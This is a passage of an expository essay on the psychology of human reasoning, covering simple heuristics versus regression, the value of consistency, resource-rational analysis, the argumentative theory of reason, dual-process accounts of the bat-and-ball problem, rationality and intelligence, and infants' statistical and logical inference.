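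A fuller model would give every clue a weight and add them up. If the weights are 8, 4, 2 and 1, A scores 4 and B scores 2 + 1 = 3, so the full model also picks A. With these weights, the two methods always agree, because each weight is greater than the sum of all those after it. If the last three weights were 4, 3 and 3, B would win by 6 to 4 and take-the-best would give the wrong answer. Whether ignoring information is foolish therefore depends on how the clues are related in the world. Arkes and colleagues cite a study of 51 environments in which conditions that make the two methods agree held for at least 90 per cent of comparisons.

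Take-the-best sometimes predicts better than multiple regression, a standard statistical method that finds the best weight for every clue. Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein compared the two on 20 real prediction problems, fitting each method to half of the data and testing it on the other half. On the first half, regression was right 77 per cent of the time and take-the-best 75. On the second half, regression fell to 68 per cent and take-the-best to 71, although take-the-best used fewer than three clues on average. Regression lost more accuracy because it had fitted its weights to chance patterns in the first half that didn't recur.

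The advantage of simple rules over regression is small and depends on having limited data, since regression's weights become stable with enough data. But small samples and changing circumstances are common in life. Gigerenzer reports that researchers at the Bank of England worked with his group on similarly simple rules for predicting bank failures. It is harder for the theory to explain how people know which heuristic suits which environment. If they often choose badly, having good heuristics won't make them good reasoners.

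### Is consistency a virtue?

Arkes and colleagues argue that consistency has little value on its own. Someone who gives a 99.9 per cent chance that HIV causes AIDS and a 1 per cent chance that it doesn't is nearly right, but has broken the rules of probability because the two add up to more than 100 per cent. Someone who gives a 1 per cent chance that it does and a 99 per cent chance that it doesn't is consistent, but might refuse treatment that would save lives. By one estimate, the South African government's doubts about HIV treatment led to some 330,000 deaths.

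Consistency also depends on what a person is trying to do. Arkes and colleagues borrow an example from the economist Amartya Sen, in which a polite guest passes up the last apple in a bowl but takes an apple when there are two. Adding an apple reverses his choice between taking one and taking none, which breaks a standard rule of decision theory. A defender of the rule can reply that taking the last apple and taking an apple that leaves one for someone else are different options, so the guest is consistent. This is a fair reply, but it supports Sen's point, because describing the options that way requires knowing about the guest's manners.

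Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea could in theory keep paying a penny for each swap and lose money indefinitely. Arkes and colleagues searched 107 articles and found no demonstration that this had happened to anybody. They also looked through 1,036 articles on people who choose one gamble but put a higher price on another, and found only four studies that tested whether this cost anybody anything. In one of these, a third of choices were inconsistent at first, but fewer than 5 per cent were after nine rounds in which traders exploited the inconsistency.

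Arkes and colleagues concede that inconsistency may do harm that has gone unnoticed, since few researchers had looked for it. In the trading experiments, people lost money by being inconsistent and then became consistent, which suggests that consistency is worth having when someone is ready to take advantage. Many of the classic errors are inaccurate as well as inconsistent. A doctor who tells a woman that she has a 75 per cent chance of cancer, when the chance is 8 per cent, does badly by both Gigerenzer's standard and Kahneman's.

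### Counting the cost of thinking

The psychologists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths keep the idea of an ideal calculation but count the time and effort that calculating takes. In their *resource-rational analysis*, the best way for a human to think is the one that gives the greatest expected benefit after subtracting that time and effort, chosen from those the brain can carry out.

Suppose a man is choosing between two restaurants. Each past visit he remembers has a 70 per cent chance of pointing to the better one, and he goes with the majority. The better restaurant is worth £10 more to him, and remembering each visit takes time worth 30p to him.

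| Visits recalled | Chance of choosing the better restaurant | Expected benefit | Cost of recalling | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | £7.00 | £0.30 | £6.70 |
| 3 | 78.4% | £7.84 | £0.90 | £6.94 |
| 5 | 83.7% | £8.37 | £1.50 | £6.87 |

He should stop at three, even though he will choose the worse restaurant more than a fifth of the time and would look careless to an observer who saw only his choices.

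Lieder and Griffiths use this idea to explain anchoring, the tendency for estimates to stay too close to their starting point. Someone guessing the boiling point of water on top of Everest may start from 100 °C and adjust downwards, but will usually stop too soon. If each adjustment takes effort and improves the guess by less than the last, stopping early may be sensible.

Researchers using resource-rational analysis could excuse any mistake by assuming that avoiding it takes enough time or effort. They need to estimate the time or effort independently and then predict something, for example that people will make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. A small payment reduced the Linda error in the experiment by Charness, Karni and Levin, but rewards made little difference to overconfidence. Resource-rational analysis therefore explains some errors much better than others.

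### Does this lower the bar?

Pothos and Pleskac (2022), in *Rethinking Rationality*, ask whether the limits of a mind should change what counts as rational for it, or only what it can achieve. They point out that in medicine and law we want the best possible decisions, not merely adequate ones. Similarly, an engineer's short memory doesn't make a bridge sound. Lieder and Griffiths can answer that they are evaluating the thinker, not the bridge, since it makes no sense to blame people for failing to do what no human brain can do. But people can solve the mammogram problem with paper and a few minutes, so this defence doesn't apply to it.

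Another objection is that the setting in which people reason well has largely gone. The psychologist Keith Stanovich argues that modern life increasingly presents people with problems their natural shortcuts were not made for, such as pensions, medical statistics and advertising designed to exploit those shortcuts. A hunter who mistakes a rare danger for a common one may lose an afternoon, but a patient who makes the same mistake about a test result may have an operation she doesn't need. On this view, even if people reason well in their proper setting, that is little help to them outside it.

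Gigerenzer replies that we can change the setting. Doctors and courts can use natural frequencies, and experts can work out which simple rules suit which tasks. This is a good answer when the person presenting the information wants others to understand it, but a prosecutor with weak DNA evidence may prefer percentages because they are harder to understand.

### Reason as a tool for arguing

Mercier and Sperber, in a 2011 article and in *The Enigma of Reason* (2017), propose that reason evolved for dealing with other people. Human beings depend on what others tell them, and others may be mistaken or lying. Listeners therefore need a way to judge what they hear, and speakers need a way to convince wary listeners. Giving and evaluating reasons serve both purposes.

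People who have to produce reasons mostly find reasons for their own side, and are easily satisfied with them. Mercier and Sperber say we should expect this of someone trying to persuade, though it would look like a defect if reason were only for finding truth. They add that it saves effort, because the other person will point out the weaknesses. They expect people to be more demanding when they evaluate other people's reasons, since accepting a bad argument could mislead them.

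An experiment by Emmanuel Trouche, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and Mercier tested this prediction. Participants solved simple logical problems and gave a reason for each answer. Later they judged whether other people's answers and reasons were good enough to change their minds, but one of these answers, with its reason, was their own. About half of the participants did not notice, and more than half of those rejected the argument they had given a few minutes earlier. They were more likely to reject it when it was bad. So they could recognise bad arguments, but often did so only when they thought the arguments were someone else's.

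If Mercier and Sperber are right, people should do better when they discuss a problem. In 1998 David Moshman and Molly Geil gave undergraduates an abstract selection task. Of the 32 who worked alone, 9 per cent chose the right cards, compared with 75 per cent of the 20 groups of five or six.

If 9 per cent of individuals can solve the task, too few groups would have contained a solver to explain how many groups succeeded. The chance that a group of five contains at least one solver is 1 − 0.91⁵, or about 38 per cent, and for a group of six it is about 43 per cent. So even if every solver had convinced the rest, fewer than half of the groups should have succeeded. Moshman and Geil concluded that the groups had reasoned their way to an answer together, and had not just copied a clever member or given in to pressure. But few people worked alone, so the 9 per cent figure is uncertain. If the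 true rate were 20 per cent, between 67 and 74 per cent of groups would have contained a solver, and the groups' success would need little further explanation.

Even on that less exciting reading, discussion was valuable, because it let the solvers prevail over majorities who were confident in the wrong answer. Groups don't generally adopt whatever a single member says. Trouche, Mercier and Emmanuel Sander later found that the quality of the arguments explained the solvers' success better than the confidence of the person making them. When Mercier and colleagues asked people in another study to guess how well groups would do on such tasks, even psychologists who study reasoning guessed far too low.

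These participants were mostly Western students, who may be unusually comfortable with open disagreement. Mercier and his Japanese and French colleagues therefore gave a standard logical problem to participants in Japan, where politeness and a Confucian tradition are supposed to discourage argument. The participants still did significantly better in groups than alone. Mercier also worked with Thomas Castelain and others in a K'iche' Maya community in Guatemala, among people with little schooling, and again found that discussion improved their answers. Although these are only two places, they are different enough from an American campus to make it unlikely that the benefits of argument come from a university education.

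The benefits of discussion are clearest for problems whose answer someone can demonstrate to others. In politics and morals, people who already agree often leave a discussion with more extreme opinions. Mercier and Sperber expect this, because nobody has a motive to look for flaws in the shared view. Their theory therefore predicts that argument helps when people disagree and share an interest in the right answer, conditions that many real arguments don't meet.

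Critics have also objected that people often reason well alone, for instance when they plan a journey or work out why a car won't start. Mercier and Sperber can reply that the ability evolved for something else and people later found this use for it, much as we use our hands to play the piano. But the evidence about groups doesn't show which use came first, or even that reason is a biological adaptation. Children everywhere grow up among people who demand and offer reasons, so each generation might acquire the practice from the last, as McDowell thinks.

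### Changing the setting or training the person

If people reason well in the right setting, then a society that wants better reasoning can either train people or provide that setting. A hospital could teach every patient Bayes' rule, or it could print "9 of the 108 women with a positive result have cancer" on its leaflets. The leaflets are cheaper and reach people who would never attend a lesson. On this view, presenting information more clearly could achieve some of what Aristotle and Locke hoped to get from upbringing and practice.

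Changing the setting doesn't always work, though. Some governments have made everyone an organ donor unless they opt out, expecting people to accept whatever the form assumes. This raises the number of potential donors, but Gigerenzer cites a comparison of 17 countries that do this with 18 that don't, which found no difference in donations. People can go along with a default without doing anything, whereas natural frequencies give them something to reason with. Gigerenzer objects to defaults partly because using them treats people as unable to learn.

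His own proposal mixes the two. He wants people to learn to translate percentages into natural frequencies themselves. He reports that about 80 per cent of 1,000 gynaecologists he taught could not interpret a positive mammogram at first, but almost all could after an hour. He says most fourth-graders can already solve such problems with suitable pictures or symbols. This still requires teaching, but much less than Locke's long apprenticeship in geometry, because it relies on abilities the learners already have.

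Resource-rational analysis suggests that training helps in a different way, by reducing the effort a way of thinking takes. Someone who has done many sums of one kind may find it worth the effort to work out another, where a beginner would sensibly guess. This is close to Aristotle's account of habit, although he thought habit also changed what people wanted to get right.

According to Mercier and Sperber's theory, reasoning with other people matters more than being taught to reason. A jury or a research seminar can correct its members' mistakes without making any of them less biased, as long as they disagree and have to answer each other. Locke recommended talking to people unlike oneself to improve one's own understanding, but on this theory people might reason better only while the group is together. Someone who has to decide alone, such as a doctor on a night shift, would then need to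 have learned to raise the objections a colleague would have made.

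## Why people err: missing ability, missing knowledge or unused ability

Most people who hear that a test for a rare disease has come back positive overestimate the chance that the patient has the disease. This may be because the human mind can't handle such a problem, because nobody has taught them how to solve it, or because they could work it out but don't. If the mind can't do it, Slovic and his colleagues were right that people lack the correct "programs". If teaching would correct the mistake, that favours the view that people become rational through cultivation. If people have the ability but don't use it, that favours the view that they are rational by nature, because they don't lose the ability by leaving it unused.

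The last inference needs some care, because finding an unused ability shows that people can reason better than their answers suggest, but not where the ability came from. They may have learned it at school.

### Fast answers and slow ones

A bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. What does the ball cost? Most people think of 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. If the ball costs b, the bat costs b + 1.00, so

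b + (b + 1.00) = 1.10, which gives 2b = 0.10 and b = 0.05.

The ball costs 5 cents. *The Bat and Ball Problem Revisited* cites a review of 118 studies, which found that about 32 per cent of people get this right.

The usual explanation is *dual-process theory*, which distinguishes fast, effortless thinking from slow, effortful thinking. Evans and Stanovich (2013), two of its main defenders, trace it to work of the 1970s and 1980s. Frederick (2005), in *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making*, contrasts recognising a maths teacher's face, which is instant and effortless, with finding the square root of 19,163, which takes a method and some determination. Many psychologists call the fast kind of thinking "System 1" and the slow kind "System 2". On the standard version of the theory, System 1 supplies an answer by default, and people often accept it without checking because slow thinking is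 tiring.

The theory allows for both the mistakes and the successes that psychologists have found. Samuels and Stich describe it as a middle way between the bleak view and the optimism of evolutionary psychologists. They report an account in which natural selection shaped fast thinking for the problems our ancestors faced, while slow thinking evolved later and depends more on culture and schooling.

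Frederick had some evidence that people think of "10 cents" first. In the margins of the answer sheets, people had often crossed out 10 cents next to 5 cents, but never the reverse. Those who answered 10 cents guessed that 92 per cent of people would solve the problem, while those who answered 5 cents guessed 62 per cent, presumably because they had noticed the tempting wrong answer.

He combined this problem with two others to make the Cognitive Reflection Test. One asks how long 100 machines take to make 100 widgets if 5 machines make 5 widgets in 5 minutes (the answer is 5 minutes). The other asks on which day a patch of lily pads that doubles in size every day covers half of a lake, if it covers the whole lake on day 48 (the answer is day 47). Of 3,428 people, mostly American students, 17 per cent solved all three problems and 33 per cent solved none. Even at the Massachusetts Institute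 of Technology, only 48 per cent of those tested solved all three.

### Would people get it right if they tried?

In 2005 Frederick thought that anyone who reflected for a moment on the bat-and-ball problem would see that 10 cents was wrong, and that seeing this nearly solved the problem. If so, the mistake is a clear case of unused ability, because almost everyone can add 10 cents to $1.00 or subtract it. In 2023 he and Andrew Meyer published 59 studies that made him more pessimistic.

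*New results on the bat-and-ball problem* (Sex, Drugs and Economics, 2023) gives Meyer and Frederick's main figures. In one comparison, 13 per cent of people solved the problem unaided, and 23 per cent did so after a warning that many people miss it. Telling people that the answer was not 10 cents raised success by about 20 percentage points, but many, and in some studies most, still got it wrong. Meyer and Frederick call those who then found the right answer "careless" and the rest "hopeless", meaning unable or unwilling to work it out.

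Another version multiplied the prices by a hundred and asked people to consider whether the answer could be $5. Only 31 per cent gave that answer. The share rose to 77 per cent when the question stated that the answer was $5 and told people to enter 5. Marginal Revolution's *The Bat the Ball and the Hopeless* (2023) points out that nobody was paid for being right, so some people may have been joking, though its author doubts that this explains the results. Inattention also seems a likely cause, since some people barely read the questions in online surveys.

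Inattention explains less of the results when Meyer and Frederick changed the prices. Success rose from 14 to 57 per cent as they reduced the price difference between the bat and the ball. They suggest that people check their first answer, but only roughly, and accept it if it is nearly right. A dollar bat and a 10-cent ball differ by 90 cents, which is close to the required dollar. If the bat cost only 10 cents more than the ball, subtracting that difference from the total would give a ball at a dollar and a bat at 10 cents, which is plainly the wrong way round. This may also explain Frederick's earlier finding that people do much better when a banana and a bagel cost 37 cents together and the banana costs 13 cents more.

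Money does make a small difference. In *Rationally Irrational*, Sirota, Juanchich and Holford (2023) gave 1,210 British adults ten problems of this kind and then, without warning, asked them to solve all ten again. On average, people got 37 per cent right the first time and 47 per cent the second. Some people were also told the most common wrong answer, some could earn 10p for each right answer, and some got both. The table leaves out people who said they had looked for answers elsewhere.

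| Second attempt | Share of first-round errors corrected |
|---|---|
| No help, no bonus | 13% |
| Bonus only | 16% |
| Common wrong answer ruled out | 23% |
| Common wrong answer ruled out, and bonus | 27% |

Sirota and colleagues think that people weigh the chance of success and the reward against the effort. If someone thinks she has a 30 per cent chance of finding the answer, a 10p bonus is worth 3p to her, and she may reasonably decide that it isn't worth a minute's thought. In later experiments, the researchers explained the right answer to participants but made some of them do an extra sorting task if they wanted to change theirs. Those participants corrected fewer errors than the others.

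Some of the errors reflect unused ability, because people could have corrected them and didn't bother. But nearly three-quarters of the errors remained after both the hint and the bonus. A 10p bonus is a weak test, though, and nobody knows how many people would have succeeded for £50.

### What intelligence predicts

From the late 1990s Keith Stanovich and Richard West gave university students many of the classic reasoning tasks. Students who did well on one task tended to do well on others, and they tended to have higher scores on the SAT, the American college entrance test. If errors were mere slips, like saying "par cark", a person who made an error on one task would be no more likely than anyone else to make one on another. A defender of Cohen could reply that a short memory is a lasting trait and still belongs to performance. But then some people would have to possess a principle that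 they regularly fail to apply, which makes their competence hard to recognise.

Cognitive ability is strongly linked to performance on some reasoning tasks but not on others. In the seven studies of *On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability*, Stanovich and West (2008) found that many biases were uncorrelated with ability. These included the Linda effect, the effect of describing the same plan in terms of lives saved or lives lost, and the tendency to keep spending on something because of money already spent. Students with higher ability did better on Wason's four-card task and on arguments whose logic conflicts with what people believe.

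The British Psychological Society's *What intelligence tests miss* explains that the Linda and lives-saved effects are largely independent of intelligence when each person sees only one version of the problem. People who read both descriptions of the disease plans can notice that they match, and more intelligent people are more likely to do so. With only one description, people have nothing to compare, so their ability doesn't help because they don't realise they need it.

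Bias towards one's own side is the most striking case. Stanovich's group asked students about 15 policy issues on which people's opinions influenced their beliefs about the facts. For example, George W. Bush's voters were more likely than John Kerry's to think that invading Iraq had made Americans safer from terrorists. The more able students were no less biased on any of the 15 issues.

Where Stanovich and West found a link with ability, the correlations were mostly between about 0.2 and 0.5. Squaring these shows that ability predicted roughly 4 to 25 per cent of the differences between people in reasoning. In an interview with Hale (2010), Stanovich's laboratory called the correlations "surprisingly low", since most mental tests correlate more strongly with one another.

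These figures probably understate the link, because university students differ less in ability than the public does, and a single puzzle is a crude measure of rationality. In *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence*, Burgoyne and colleagues (2021) tested 331 people and used a statistical method that extracts what several tests have in common. They found a correlation of 0.54 between rationality and intelligence, which is strong by the standards of psychology but leaves about 70 per cent of the differences in rationality unexplained.

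### Do able people show which answer is right?

Stanovich and West also used these differences in the dispute about standards. Critics such as Gigerenzer say that experimenters often score people against the wrong norm. In 1999 Stanovich and West replied with the understanding/acceptance principle, which says that the better people understand a sound principle of reasoning, the more readily they accept it. If so, we can identify the sound answer by seeing which one people favour more when they understand the problem better, whether because somebody has explained the arguments to them or because they are abler or think harder.

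On most of the tasks, people moved towards the textbook answer. This counts against the idea that ordinary people interpreted the question sensibly and the experimenters misjudged them. If that were so, the abler students should have been the first to interpret it that way.

Able students have spent years in schools that reward textbook answers, so their agreement with those answers may show only what schooled people find convincing, just as Coppée's readers presumably agreed with him about overdue dice. Stanovich and West also gave people arguments on both sides, and more people switched to the textbook answer than away from it. This is better evidence than the correlation with ability, because a person who changes her mind after hearing both arguments is responding to them and not merely to her schooling.

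The principle also has trouble with Bayes' rule, whose arithmetic nobody doubts. On some problems about rare events, of the same type as the Harvard one, abler students were no more likely than others to give the answer the rule requires. The better conclusion is that few of the students, able or not, had learned the rule, but under the principle their answers would be a reason to doubt it. So agreement among able people is good evidence only when they know enough for their ability to help.

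### Processing power, mindware and dispositions

Stanovich explains these patterns by dividing the causes of good reasoning into three. *Processing power* is the capacity to hold information in mind and work on it all at once, including the ability to resist a tempting answer. *Mindware* is his word for learned rules and concepts, such as those of probability. *Thinking dispositions* are lasting tendencies, such as a readiness to look for evidence against one's own view.

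A doctor interpreting a positive test result needs all three. She needs the mindware, in this case the knowledge that the rarity of the disease matters. She also needs the inclination to question the 95 per cent that comes to mind, and enough processing power to do the calculation. A very intelligent doctor who has never learned about base rates will fail, and so will one who has learned about them but is satisfied with her first thought.

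According to Stanovich, intelligence tests are good at measuring ability, but bad at measuring whether people have the knowledge that reasoning requires and whether they use their ability. Test takers know that each question needs careful thought, and they have no stake in whether the answer is B or C. Outside the test, people have to decide for themselves when to think carefully, and they often want a particular answer to be true. Stanovich therefore doesn't find it odd that some intelligent people believe foolish things. Sirota and colleagues support this view by citing several studies in which people's motivation to think, or to be rational, predicted how well they reasoned even after the researchers had allowed for ability.

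Dividing errors into missing ability, missing knowledge and unused ability is useful, but the three are hard to separate in practice. People with more processing power learn mindware faster, and people who enjoy thinking presumably pick up more of it. Burgoyne and colleagues found a large overlap, as one would expect if the three develop together. Stanovich's case is strongest for own-side bias, where ability makes no difference.

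Mindware comes from other people, and thinking dispositions come partly from habit, which matters for whether humans are rational by nature. If Stanovich is right, Locke was correct that a good mind needs knowledge and practice. Locke also thought that this practice would make people examine their own party's maxims, but the evidence on own-side bias gives that claim less support.

### When the right answer comes first

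According to the standard version of dual-process theory, a person who solves the bat-and-ball problem first thinks of 10 cents, then checks and corrects it. The psychologist Wim De Neys and his colleagues have tested this by asking people for two answers. People first give whatever answer comes to mind, against a short deadline and while remembering something else, such as a pattern of dots. This should leave them little chance of slow thinking. They then see the problem again and can take as long as they like.

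*The Smart System 1* (Bago and De Neys, 2019) reports seven studies of the bat-and-ball problem run in this way. Many of the people who ended up with 5 cents had already given that answer under pressure. *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking* (De Neys, 2023) reviews this and similar work and concludes that people who reach the right answer usually had it from the start, and that correcting a wrong first answer is rare. It also cites a large study in which time pressure and similar constraints reduced accuracy on a range of classic problems only from 62 to 52 per cent. These results are about the people who succeed, though, and most people get the bat-and-ball problem wrong both times.

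De Neys thinks that even people who give the wrong answer have some sense of the right one. One of his examples offers a prize for drawing a red marble, either from a small tray with 1 red marble in 10 or from a large tray with 9 in 100. The small tray gives the better chance, 10 per cent against 9, but many people choose the large one because it has more red marbles. If the large tray has 11 red marbles, it is the better choice. People who choose the large tray in both cases tend to be slower and less confident when it has only 9, which suggests that something about the choice bothers them. In *Second-guess*, Bago, Raoelison and De Neys (2019) let people guess the price of the ball in the bat-and-ball problem a second time. Those who had first said 10 cents mostly guessed lower, so they seemed to know that their answer was too high, though not by how much.

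De Neys has an argument for this view that doesn't depend on any one experiment. If only slow thinking could produce the right answer, people would have to think slowly to discover that they needed to. He thinks people can sense that a problem is difficult only because fast thinking has already produced two rival answers.

The evidence has several critics:

- Meyer and Frederick doubt that most correct answers are intuitive. Nick Byrd, in *The Bat And Ball Problem 20 Years Later*, puts the disagreement down to how often, and by what process, people are right without reflecting. When his team had people think aloud, the share of correct answers that came without reflection ranged from about 20 to 80 per cent, with the higher rates on the bat-and-ball problem.
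- De Neys accepts that no deadline can rule out slow thinking completely, since nobody has said how many seconds of thought make an answer "slow".
- Feiman (2023), in *Conflict Paradigms Cannot Reveal Competence*, objects that measuring how one mental process interferes with another tells us little about how either works on its own.
- People may be responding to the look of an argument and not to its logic. *Conflict detection with invalid inferences*, whose subtitle is "All heuristics, no logic", points to experiments in which people with less working memory to spare were worse at telling valid arguments from invalid ones. If a feel for logic were effortless, this should have made little difference.

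Sirota and colleagues' results also fit badly with the idea of a nagging doubt. When people saw the same problems again without any hint, they corrected few of their wrong answers, yet their confidence on those problems rose by about 7 points out of 100. Vague unease may well slow people down without making them doubt their answers for long.

The newest studies have not settled this. Beucler (2025), in *Moses illusions, fast and slow*, used the two-answer method on a question about how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark. Most people answer "two" without noticing that it was Noah. Beucler's three experiments count against the view that people who miss this have no sense of their mistake, and that people who catch it do so by correcting a first answer. *Exploring Logical Intuition in Base-Rate Problems Using the Instructional Manipulation Paradigm* (2025) also supports the view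 that people have fast access to the rules. Forst and Glöckner (2026), in *Intuitive and deliberate decisions can be accounted for by the same cognitive process model*, question whether there are two kinds of thinking at all. They told 128 people to decide either intuitively or deliberately. The instructions changed how long people took and how deciding felt, but a single model could account for both kinds of decision.

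People who get the right answer immediately may have learned to do so. *How cognitive ability and logical intuition evolve during middle and high school* (Petrova, 2026) reports that clever adults tend to have accurate gut instincts, but that teenagers still rely on slow thinking to solve logical puzzles and develop correct intuitions later. We would expect this if a rule that people first apply with effort becomes automatic with use, as reading does. Aristotle's habituation works in the same way. Fast correct answers are therefore at least as much evidence of acquired habit as of inborn logic.

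### Recognising a good inference

The psychologist Robyn Dawes noticed that people are poor at producing logical conclusions but rather good at recognising whether a conclusion is justified. He suggested that this is because they usually consider only some of the possibilities. Someone who sees a wet street and doesn't think of a burst pipe may infer that it rained, but he recognises that the conclusion isn't justified as soon as somebody mentions the pipe. Dawes applied the same idea to probability. On his account, people who answer 95 per cent in the Harvard problem are considering only one of the numbers in Bayes' rule.

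If Dawes is right, people are more competent than their answers show, and they err because they don't consider all the possibilities. His account fits the evidence that groups solve the four-card task much better than individuals, since one member can point out the card that the others overlooked. It also fits the dismay of the doctors when Tversky and Kahneman showed them their errors.

But people don't always recognise the better answer when they see it. Most of the 58 students who read two arguments about Linda preferred the wrong one, and most of the people whom Meyer and Frederick asked to consider $5 did not adopt it. In both cases, people already found the wrong answer attractive. People seem to recognise the right answer well when they have merely overlooked something, and much less well when they have to give up a view they like. Philoponus's distinction between the pupil with no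 opinion and the pupil with a false one applies here too.

### Different tasks, different causes

No single explanation covers all the classic errors. Missing knowledge best explains the errors on the rare-disease problem. Ability did little to help on such problems, but an hour of Gigerenzer's teaching was enough for almost all of his gynaecologists, who could do the arithmetic once they knew which numbers to use.

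The four-card problem is different, because the rule is short and everyone understands it, but applying it means keeping several possibilities in mind and resisting the obvious choice. People with higher cognitive ability do better on it, which shows that processing power matters. Most people can still follow the solution, so they have the capacity for logic but lack the processing power to work out the answer on their own.

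Own-side bias looks most like unused ability. In an experiment by Trouche and colleagues, people found the flaws in their own arguments when they thought the arguments were somebody else's. They had the skill but weren't inclined to use it on arguments they knew were their own, and more intelligence doesn't make people more inclined to do so.

People who see only one wording of the disease plans can't be blamed for failing to compare it with another. They could still ask how many will die if 200 of 600 live, which takes no special knowledge, but few people have the habit of rewording a question before answering it.

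The bat-and-ball problem is the hardest to classify. Almost everyone knows enough arithmetic to check the answer, so neither missing knowledge nor missing intelligence in the ordinary sense explains all the errors. Careless people need only a little more effort to get it right. The others, if they check at all, check in a way that their first answer has already influenced. Of all the results, this comes closest to the fault in the mind that Slovic and his colleagues suspected, although it affects only some people and is about half as common when the wrong answer is less nearly right.

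## What reasoning appears without schooling

Most participants in the classic experiments on reasoning had spent at least ten years in school, so their answers can't show how people reason without it. Better evidence comes from babies, small children, adults who never went to school, and deaf people who grew up without a full language.

### Babies and random samples

Babies can't answer questions, so researchers time how long they look at an event, on the assumption that they look longer at what surprises them. In 2008 the psychologists Fei Xu and Vashti Garcia used this method to test whether eight-month-olds expect a random sample to resemble the collection it comes from. *8-month-old infants use intuitive statistics* (Bownds, 2008) quotes their account of the first experiment. An experimenter shook a closed box, shut her eyes and took out five ping-pong balls, either four red and one white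 or one red and four white. She then opened the front of the box, showing some babies mostly red balls and others mostly white. On average, the babies looked for 9.9 seconds when the sample didn't match the box and 7.5 seconds when it did.

Kayhan, Gredeback and Lindskog (2017) give the example of a box with 70 red balls and 5 white ones. There are 17,259,390 ways to take five balls out of those 75. There are 916,895 ways to choose four of the red balls and 5 ways to choose one of the white, so

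P(4 red, 1 white) = (916,895 × 5) ÷ 17,259,390 ≈ 0.27.

There are only 70 ways to choose one red ball and 5 ways to choose four white ones, so

P(1 red, 4 white) = (70 × 5) ÷ 17,259,390 ≈ 0.00002.

The mostly white sample is about 13,000 times less likely, so a baby would need only a crude sense of likelihood to find it odd.

Babies might look longer at a mostly white sample from a mostly red box just because they like the contrast in colour. To test this, Xu and Garcia had the experimenter take the balls from her pocket instead, so that the box gave no reason to expect either sample. Eight-month-olds then looked about equally long at both. Denison, Reed and Xu (2012) report in *The emergence of probabilistic reasoning in very young infants* that six-month-olds still looked longer at the contrasting sample, so they designed a test without that contrast. They put two boxes on the stage, one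 with 60 pink balls and 15 yellow and the other the reverse, and showed the contents of both at the end of every trial. The sixteen six-month-olds looked at improbable samples for 8.6 seconds and probable ones for 6.0 seconds. Sixteen babies of four and a half months showed no reliable difference.

Teglas, Bonatti and two colleagues (2007) showed twenty twelve-month-olds films of bouncing objects, three of one kind and one of another. The infants looked for 12.6 seconds at the improbable outcome and 9.3 seconds at the probable one.

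Infants and preschoolers have done less well on other tests. In an earlier study, twelve-month-olds had crawled towards the cup that was more likely to hold their favourite lollipop, but their parents could see the jars and may have steered them. Placì, Fischer and Rakoczy (2020), in *Do infants and preschoolers quantify probabilities based on proportions?*, made the parents wear opaque glasses. The experimenter drew an egg from each of two boxes. In one, 9 of the 12 eggs had a toy inside, and in the other, 16 of 64 did. Only 17 of 34 infants and 18 of 34 children aged three and four chose the egg from the box with the higher proportion of toys. The infants' failure is hard to interpret, because they did little better when every egg in one box had a toy and no egg in the other did. The older children mostly passed that easier test, so their failure to use proportions is probably more informative.

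Looking time is also a crude measure. Yeung, Denison and Johnson (2016), in *Infants’ Looking to Surprising Events*, showed 19 babies a ball coming out of a container in which none, half or all of the balls were that colour. The babies looked at the scene for equally long in all three cases, even though the first was impossible, but an eye tracker showed that they looked more at the ball and its container when the event was less likely. Finding no difference in looking time is therefore weak evidence that babies lack an ability. *Expecting the Unexpected* (2024) replicated the original effect in infants of 12 to 17 months, with a difference of about a third of a standard deviation, so the effect is probably real but modest.

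Babies respond to proportions, but the Harvard doctors ignored them. *Experiencing statistical information improves children's and adults' inferences* suggests that this is partly due to the form of the information, since babies watch samples and adults usually get descriptions of them. Gigerenzer's participants also paid more attention to base rates when they drew the descriptions from an urn themselves. But a baby who looks for two seconds longer hasn't estimated a probability, and nothing in these experiments suggests that babies can.

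### Working out what is in the cup

If a toy is in one of two places and it isn't in the first, it must be in the second. Logicians call this the disjunctive syllogism (A or B; not A; therefore B). In 2018, Cesana-Arlotti, Martín and colleagues reported evidence that babies draw this inference before they can talk much (*Precursors of logical reasoning in preverbal human infants*).

Infants of 12 and 19 months watched cartoons, with 24 infants in each experiment. Two objects with identical tops, such as an umbrella and a doll, went behind a screen. A cup then scooped up one of them, leaving only its top visible. The screen dropped and revealed the umbrella, so the cup had to contain the doll. When the cup contained an umbrella, the 19-month-olds looked for 10.5 seconds, compared with 7.7 when it contained the doll. The 12-month-olds looked for 7.6 and 6.2 seconds.

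The infants might only have noticed that the umbrella appeared twice in a row. In a second version, the umbrella came out from behind the screen and went back, and then either the umbrella or the doll came out. This time only the umbrella was a possible ending, because the doll was in the cup. Both age groups looked longer at the doll.

Cesana-Arlotti and colleagues also looked for signs of the inference as it happened. They compared these cartoons with others in which the infants saw which object the cup picked up. When the umbrella appeared, the infants' pupils widened more if they had to infer what was in the cup, which suggests mental effort. When they had to infer it, they also looked from the umbrella to the cup in 71 per cent of trials, compared with 50 per cent in the other cartoons. Adults showed much the same pattern, at a different speed.

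Jasbi, Bohn and colleagues (2019), in *Comment on Cesana-Arlotti et al. (2018)*, think that infants could do all this by keeping track of objects. The infants know that there are two objects and two places, so once they know where the umbrella is, they put the other object in the remaining place. Similarly, a cloakroom attendant with two coats and two guests can give one guest her coat and hand the other coat to the other guest without wondering whose it is. Jasbi and colleagues add that the difference in gaze shifts was not significant for the 12-month-olds alone.

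This explanation works only if there are two objects to match with two places. In *The development of reasoning by exclusion in infancy*, Feiman, Mody and Carey (2022) therefore used other tasks, such as finding one object when one of two hiding places is empty. Across five studies, infants failed at 15 months, had fragile success at 17 months and succeeded robustly by 20 months. Cesana-Arlotti and colleagues acknowledge that the early logic may depend on the ability to track objects.

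More recent work favours an earlier start. *Core Logic* (Wang and Cesana-Arlotti, 2025) reports three preregistered experiments on adults and 14-month-olds. The infants were surprised when someone acted against a preference that the infants could only have worked out by elimination. Object tracking doesn't easily explain this, because the conclusion is about what a person likes. ICREA's *Infants use logic to reduce uncertainty in learning* describes another sign of reasoning by elimination. Infants who hear a new word while already looking at an unfamiliar object glance at the familiar object beside it, apparently to rule it out, and then look back.

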